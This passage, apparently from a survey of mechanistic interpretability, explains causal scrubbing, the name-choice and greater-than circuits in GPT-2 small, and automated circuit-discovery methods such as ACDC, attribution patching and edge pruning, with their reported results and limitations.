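The researcher writes down a simple computation that a person can follow and matches each of its steps to a part of the model. In the post's example, the input includes three numbers. Part A of the model is supposed to represent whether the first number is greater than 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is. Part C is supposed to be irrelevant. This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

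- A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
- C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that feed into A.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes random replacements throughout the model at once. Activations that are unimportant under the hypothesis are replaced with those from any other input, and important ones with those from inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still perform as well on average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a special case that makes no claim about which inputs are equivalent. Someone who believes an induction head ignores capitalisation, for instance, could test this with causal scrubbing by swapping "Mary" for "mary" inside an important route, but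 could not express it in path patching, where a hypothesis is only a list of important routes.

The extra detail requires more computation. Path patching combines two inputs in each run. Redwood Research also tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, and testing the most detailed one combined up to 51 inputs. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A more specific hypothesis also allows more replacements, so it can fail in more ways. Two partial versions of the bracket hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, but the full version recovered 72%.

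A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), examines what appears to be the same two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used. Its experiments use little of causal scrubbing's extra power and amount to path patching, because every step in the interpretation passes on its input unchanged and each text has a single replacement text. The textbook hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss, and a refined one recovered 86%. These figures are not comparable with 28.2% and 73.5%, because the post used only texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help, and it compared average losses rather than averaging the size of each change.

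Both investigations still found that the textbook account failed and that adding routes from the current token and from the last three tokens helped. The companion post also found three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their input is only the token embedding, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" has the same result as attending to the current one. Running these heads and the previous-token head unaltered gave a score of 91%. The researchers preferred the hypothesis that scored 86%, in which the three heads behave as if they always attended to the current token, because it is more specific about what those heads do.

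### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A low unexplained effect shows that the listed routes are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five components, a list containing any three has no unexplained effect, because those three always agree and decide the result, even though the other two are just as much part of the mechanism.

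The same caution applies to their experiment on how GPT-2 small completes number ranges. Among the attention heads, keeping only routes through heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovered 72.8%, and keeping eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Eight heads are therefore nearly enough on these prompts, but some of the other 136 may do the same work.

Averages can also hide errors. If patching raises the loss by 1 on one text and lowers it by 1 on another, the average unexplained effect is 1, but the difference between the average losses is 0. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial computations whose true structure was known, and found that some wrong hypotheses recovered the full loss because improvements on some inputs offset damage on others. This can happen more easily when the original model has a high loss, which leaves room for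 improvement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measures such as average KL divergence, in which errors on different examples cannot cancel.

But cancellation is sometimes useful. On questions about which of two animals is bigger, a model may favour one answer just because that word is common. Adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels this preference on average, leaving the effect of what the model has learned about animals. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* also defends average loss on the grounds that a measure comparing every output would require researchers to explain noise, including the behaviour of a randomly initialised model that has learned nothing.

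The same appendix constructs a case in which a false hypothesis makes a model look better than it is. The model has to guess a bit that it cannot compute. On easy questions a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. On hard questions a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Suppose someone claims that on hard questions the model's output represents the correct answer. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard question with an easy one on which the model happens to guess that answer. Half of the hard questions now earn 10 points. If both kinds are equally common, the average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, although the model still cannot compute the answer. In a larger hypothesis, a false gain like this could offset the loss from a real mechanism that the researcher had missed.

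Causal scrubbing also cannot show which of two features a component detects if the two always occur together in the dataset.

Every result also depends on the dataset. Suppose $f_0(x)$ is very close to $-x$ on the tested inputs, and both go straight to the output. Patching either route alone changes the output, but patching both with the same counterfactual leaves it near zero, so the pair counts as unimportant. On other inputs, $f_0$ might behave differently, and the two routes would matter. Even within the intended dataset, a finite sample can miss rare inputs with large unexplained effects.

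It is also hard to say what proportion would be good enough. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not establish how the unexplained effect relates to any practical use of an explanation. A few months after Redwood Research's post appeared, one of the researchers wrote in a comment on it, about figures such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher proposed using such scores to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help people do something else, such as construct inputs that make the model fail.

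## Circuits found in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the choice between "Mary" and "John" through GPT-2 small. They found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads at particular positions, or 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. They claim that these heads carry out a procedure a person could follow: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

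The three-name counterfactual sentences, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", don't indicate which name is the answer. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over such sentences, computed separately for each template. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them. The baseline for all their tests is the unaltered model's mean logit difference of 3.56.

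### From the logits to the name movers

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, and patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

The three helpful heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The more they attend to a name, the further they push the output towards it (the correlation is above 0.81). To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the top five tokens. It exceeds 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore call the three heads name movers.

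Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Their copy score is 98% when the sign of the OV matrix is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that these heads hedge the model's prediction to limit the loss when it is wrong.

### Why the name movers attend to "Mary"

A name mover would copy "John" just as readily as "Mary", so something has to direct its attention. The key at Mary's position can hold little information about the repetition of "John", which comes later in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs affect the name movers' queries, a link called Q-composition. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. When the researchers patched the paths from all four to those queries together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".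 The researchers call the four S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the sentence's subject.

The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John". Their output could be a signal to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the names were random or swapped, or the first two names had changed places. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

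| Signal about the name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$ fits these six numbers with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 or −1, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 in the first row, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

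Lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged, so the signal does not depend on absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead describes it as whether the first "John" comes before or after "Mary". A longer opening changes neither, so the result is consistent with both descriptions. The channel experiments on head 9.9 favour the second, since reversing one direction in that head's channel switched which of the two names the head avoided.

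### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from information that other heads have moved to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four of these other heads. The link is V-composition, because it runs through those values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads and attend to "went", the word after the first "John". The induction heads depend on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 through K-composition.

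All six heads behave the same way on repeated random tokens, which is good evidence that their attention patterns are not specific to these sentences. The circuit uses the induction heads' output in an unusual way, as a pointer to where "John" occurred. Copying "went" to the output would not help here. When the researchers patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

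Wang and colleagues did not find out how the induction heads produce the pointer, or examine the weights to check that duplicate-token heads copy position information. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less distinct attention patterns and act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' keys. The researchers think these heads amplify the position signal.

| Heads | Attend from → to | Feed | Composition |
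|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | keys of induction heads | K |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | values of S-inhibition heads | V |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | values of S-inhibition heads | V |
| Less distinct versions: 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" → first "John" or "went" | keys of S-inhibition heads | K |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | queries of name movers | Q |
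| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | logits | none |
| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → names | logits, with reversed sign | none |

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the remaining eight heads after an unexpected result. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had become the main contributors. They chose the eight strongest that had no other role and called them backup name movers. After the knockout, the negative heads also reduced the logit difference less, and 10.7 even increased it slightly.

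The backup name movers behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four of them (10.6, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) resemble weak name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. The 2% threshold for including these heads was arbitrary, but Wang and colleagues say that its exact value makes little difference to the circuit.

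### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit without the backup heads could perform the task and still be incomplete, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let $M$ be the set of the model's components, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the mean logit difference when everything outside $C$ is mean-ablated. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
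- **Completeness:** for every $K \subseteq C$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful but not complete, because knocking out $C_1$ leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 3. The union of the two is both complete and minimal. Removing a component of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ is intact, but after $K = C_2$ is knocked out, removing that component lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

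For the 26-head circuit, $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues say the circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance. A simpler 13-head circuit, without backup, negative or less distinct heads, came at least as close to the model's performance, so faithfulness alone is no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

The completeness test partly separates the full circuit from the simpler one. It removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then measures the gap between their performance. The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built up one head at a time to make the gap large. The full circuit did well on the first two kinds of subset, where the simpler one clearly failed. On the third kind, the full circuit's gap reached 3.09, almost as large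 as the whole effect being explained, and the simpler circuit's gaps were similar. One such subset was heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. These subsets mix heads from different classes, which makes it hard to work out what the circuit lacks.

In the minimality test, every head has an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. This threshold is low, and because the score is an absolute value, a head can pass without helping the circuit. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

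All of these scores were also measured with the MLP layers intact. Wang and colleagues did not ablate MLPs, layer normalisation or embeddings when they evaluated the circuit, so the 87% is the score for 26 heads together with all 12 MLP layers. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowers the model's logit difference to −1.1, and knocking out only the first has a similar effect. The first layer's role may be fairly simple, since later work treats its output as part of the token embedding. It is still unclear what the other MLP layers contribute.

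### Greater-than: a circuit built on MLP layers

In the next circuit found in GPT-2 small, MLP layers perform the central step. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible ending is above 32. They measured the total probability of two-digit endings above the start year minus the total for the rest. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%, and probability rises sharply just after the start year.

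The researchers built the counterfactual by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01", so that a patched component would favour every year after 01. Path patching to the logits identified MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. MLP layers cannot read "32" from an earlier position, so the researchers then searched for heads that feed them and found 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These heads attend from the final "17" to "32", and their output points strongly along the unembedding direction of "32".

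Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are the induction heads of the indirect-object circuit. Induction heads apply to this sentence because its last token, "17", occurred earlier and was followed by "32".

Under the logit lens, the outputs of MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. Layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years, which would rule out implausibly long wars. Layer 8 works mainly through the later layers. Patching its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its indirect routes.

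Several neurons in layer 10 can compute greater-than together. No single neuron could, because a neuron always writes along one direction, while the correct set of years changes with the start year. If one neuron favours years above 30 and another favours years above 60, the model can move the cutoff by activating them in different proportions. The outputs of the ten most important neurons in the layer add up to roughly the right pattern.

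The score was 72.7% when only the circuit's routes received the original sentence and everything else received the "01" sentence. Hanna and colleagues report this as 89.5% of the original score. Swapping the two inputs gave −36.6%, so the model favoured wrong years. Some questions about the mechanism stayed open. The start years form an ordered curve in the residual stream, which looks like a representation of number, but removing the dimensions that contain the curve changed little.

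The circuit also works for some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about something that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, until the researchers added MLP layer 7 and two more heads. When given an end year and asked for the start year, GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. An analyst who had tested only the sentences about wars might have concluded that the model understands order in general.

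### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues' hedging idea was a guess based on one kind of sentence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier components predict and that already appear in the text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

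The weights support both parts of the rule. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it. To test the QK circuit, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. The best-matching key was the token itself for 95.7% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that matches identical tokens might also pass this test. But the match was much weaker when the researchers used the first MLP layer's output for each token as the query as well as the key.

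McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its effect that lowers the logits of attended tokens the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, measured by KL divergence. The result covers the whole range of web text, so it is much broader than the indirect-object circuit, but it doesn't predict when or how strongly the head will act.

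The rule explains how the negative heads behave in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers promote "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Knocking out the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation after that knockout to the two heads.

The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name and copying it when the name movers are knocked out. In the intact model they attend to the name less because the name movers are copying it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6 already puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name in the intact model, and that its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the knockout. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduced the conditional backup effect by ablating whole groups of heads, across four sentence frames and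 both name orders.

Is a backup head a spare that switches on after damage? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is not. They vary an upstream signal by degrees, with $\lambda = 1$ for the intact model, 0 for the signal removed and −1 for the signal reversed, and model a later component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

A head with $\text{own} = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone, so an ordinary ablation makes it look as though it had been switched on. But at $\lambda = 0.5$ it contributes 1, whereas a true spare would stay at 0 until the damage passed some threshold. In the indirect-object circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach changed linearly with $\lambda$, all with negative $\gamma$. The other three heads didn't fit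 this pattern. The negative values agree with McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers suppress the backups' attention even in the intact model. Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence, however, comes from a true-or-false task in larger models.

It is less clear why models develop this compensation. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so rewards a model for working when some are missing. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for that part of the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the task strengthened the compensation for head 9.9. Its explanation is that more backup heads form, but this is untested.

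### Using the circuit to repair another task

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be little easier to understand than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for parts of the indirect-object circuit in a second task. The prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and first confirmed that it has a similar indirect-object circuit.

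GPT-2 medium differs in that its negative head, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. The head therefore makes the wrong answer less likely, and it is the most important head for the task.

Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78%) were common to both. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object, and mover heads copy a colour. The main change is between these two steps, where the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads to signal to the movers which object the question is about, in place of the three inhibition heads that would signal what to avoid. The overlap depends on a 2% cutoff for importance, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

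GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend equally to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

| Heads altered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
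| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it can't be used to fix the model in practice, but it does test the circuit. Head 19.1 lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, so it is unsurprising that intervening on it worked. Intervening on the inhibition heads is a more informative test, because if they work as they do in the indirect-object circuit, they should change where the mover heads attend. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

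### Other models and other sentences

Researchers have since tested how much the original circuit depends on the particular trained model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, the smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

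Three heads is far fewer than 26 because this test identifies only the bottleneck through which the answer passes. It excludes the heads that prepare the information and those that act on it. Under a stricter threshold, the number also differed among the five seed models. In one, it rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two models use the same heads.

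The information may vary less between models than the heads that carry it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined six models, including versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, and found low-dimensional subspaces at the second mention of the repeated name and at the final word. Intervening on these subspaces reversed the answer in every model. In GPT-2 small, removing the one at the second mention alone brought performance close to chance, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads take their information from there. In the other five models, performance fell that far only when both were removed, at least at the smallest size tested.

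The results also depend on which sentences are tested. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so they predicted that repeating the right name would cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control that mentioned the wrong name a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this example without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on it.

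Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a failure that the circuit doesn't predict. On 300 prompts, GPT-2 small's first word was the correct name 79.7% of the time. When the object was "the keys", it failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. Any word other than the correct name counted as a failure, so the model may often have continued with something like "the keys to the car" without preferring the wrong name. The logit difference would not detect such a failure. They also found a feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", that was active on almost all of the "keys" prompts, but removing it did not restore the right answer.

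The circuit is now too well known to be a good test for automated researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's classes of heads from memory but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

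## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues chose each path-patching experiment themselves, working back from the logits to the names. That is slow even in GPT-2 small, because every component can feed every later one through the residual stream. Researchers call each such connection an edge. A head in layer 0 receives input only from the embedding, but a head in layer 11 can receive it from the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLP layers. If the edges into a head's query, key and value count separately, the total is

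$$\underbrace{31{,}320}_{\text{into heads}} + \underbrace{1{,}014}_{\text{into MLP layers}} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{into the logits}} = 32{,}491 ,$$

the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give for the model. Testing each edge once would not settle the matter either, because an edge's effect depends on which other edges are intact.

### Removing one edge at a time

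Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the units of analysis. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input, and through each component's incoming edges one by one.
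3. Remove an edge provisionally, by giving the receiving component the sender's value from the counterfactual prompt. Edges removed earlier stay patched. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Make the removal permanent if
$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

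ACDC never revisits a decision, so when either of two heads is enough for the task, it misses one of them. Removing the first head it tests has no effect, so ACDC removes its edge, and the second head then becomes indispensable. The order of the search therefore determines which head stays in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer built to have that structure.

On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the sentences about two names, a run kept nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but none were negative name movers. Those appeared only at a much lower threshold, along with many heads outside that list. When ACDC used logit difference instead of KL divergence, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing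 one raises the logit difference, which the algorithm scores as an improvement.

Conmy and colleagues compared results over a range of thresholds by measuring how well ACDC separates the edges of a published circuit from all other edges. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. The docstring task in the table uses a four-layer attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions.

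| ACDC minimises | Docstring | Greater-than | Two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The task's own metric | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The lower row shows how much the choice of metric matters. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard to test against. In the docstring model, for instance, ACDC included a head that the original researchers had left out of their main circuit and added later. Conmy and colleagues therefore also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but did poorly with counterfactual activations.

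Testing each edge requires another forward pass. A run on 50 sentences took eight minutes on one A100 GPU when Conmy and colleagues treated each head as a single unit, but some larger searches took several hours.

### Scoring every edge with one gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the thousands of patches with an estimate. Let $e$ be the value that an edge carries on the original prompt, $e'$ its value on the counterfactual, and $L$ the metric. For a small change,

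$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} .$$

The last term estimates the effect of patching the edge. A component's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so the gradient is the same for all of them: it is the gradient with respect to the whole input. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} L ,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. One forward pass on each prompt supplies all the outputs. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, supplies all the $\nabla_v L$. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

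The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly. In the worked example for path patching, the second layer computes $f_1(z) = z^2$, and patching the route through $f_0$ changes that layer's input from 3 to 1. The slope at 3 is 6, so the estimated change is $-2 \times 6 = -12$, but the true change is $1 - 9 = -8$.

Errors of this kind are common in practice. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores correlated only weakly with the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overestimated the effects about twofold. Even so, EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Even a large error in an edge's score does no harm unless it puts the edge on the wrong side of the cutoff. The match improved further when Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, and they recommend using EAP first and then ACDC.

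### Averaging the gradient along the way

Between 3 and 1, the slope of $z^2$ falls steadily from 6 to 2. Its average is 4, and $-2 \times 4$ gives the correct answer, $-8$. Averaging gradients along a path between two inputs is an older technique, called integrated gradients, for scoring the importance of input words. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big),$$

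where $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. They use $m = 5$, so the method costs only a few times as much as EAP.

Blending the prompts at the embeddings keeps the amount of computation low, but it changes every edge at once. In the worked example, the network's input goes from 1 to 0, so the input of $f_1$ goes from 3 to 0, and the average slope of $f_1$ over that range is 3. The edge from $f_0$ then scores $-6$ and the direct edge $-3$. Path patching gave $-8$ and $-5$ when the edges were patched separately, and $-9$ when they were patched together. EAP-IG therefore divides the joint effect between the two edges, and its scores match neither separate effect.

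EAP-IG can also use KL divergence from the unpatched model as its metric. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is also zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because the gradients at the blended prompts are non-zero.

Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness, scaled so that 1 is the whole model's performance and 0 is its performance on the counterfactual prompts. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest where EAP failed outright. When the task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuit was not faithful at all until it had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP chose had no incoming edge in the circuit, so they carried only counterfactual information and had to be removed, which left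 the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer.

This failure is also a reason not to judge a method by its overlap with a published circuit, since a circuit can contain most of the right heads but miss one edge they all depend on. For the choice between two names, EAP-IG's circuits stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when it used logit difference, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's individual estimates also aren't consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important edges better.

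### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all judge edges one by one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose them jointly, by training. Each edge from $j$ to $i$ gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the sender's output in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the counterfactual prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the $z_{ji}$, to keep the predictions close to the full model's while a penalty pushes most edges towards 0. At the end, the program rounds every $z_{ji}$ to 0 or 1.

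The table compares the methods on sentences about two names, generated from 30 templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of edges, and each run used one H100 GPU. Lower divergence is better.

| Method | KL, 200 sentences | Time | KL, 100,000 sentences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

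According to Bhaskar and colleagues, choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits at this size do worse than chance. The comparison somewhat favours edge pruning, because it is trained to minimise the divergence reported in the table and EAP cannot use that measure. The methods were much closer on simpler tasks, including a version with a single template.

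Edge pruning needs a lot of memory. Each component receives its own mixture of inputs, so the program has to store every earlier output separately instead of one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79% of the time when the prompt gave instructions, compared with 82% for the full model. A circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87% of the time when the prompt gave worked examples, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits share 653 edges, which suggests the model handles both kinds of prompt in largely the same way. But a thousand edges is still a lot to explain, and the researchers examined only a small region by hand.

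### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the layers and divides it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. Gradients do not preserve this total. For $f_1(z) = z^2$ at $z = 3$, the slope times the input is 18, twice the output of 9, because $z$ appears in both factors. The propagation rule for products halves the slope to 3, restoring the total to 9. The estimated effect of moving from 3 to 1 is then $-6$, closer to the true $-8$ than EAP's $-12$.

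Other rules hold attention patterns and normalisation scales constant during the backward pass, much as analysts do for direct attribution. The method, called relevance patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences about two names. The most striking gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with relevance patching. Gains were generally smaller for attention outputs. The researchers scored whole components on one task, so the experiment doesn't show how well relevance patching ranks edges.

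### Benchmarks and toolkits

Each of these methods came with a comparison designed by its own inventors. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, applies the same tests to competing methods. It measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a method can't score well through one lucky choice of size. On this benchmark, attribution methods such as EAP and EAP-IG and mask-training methods such as edge pruning found better circuits than the other approaches.

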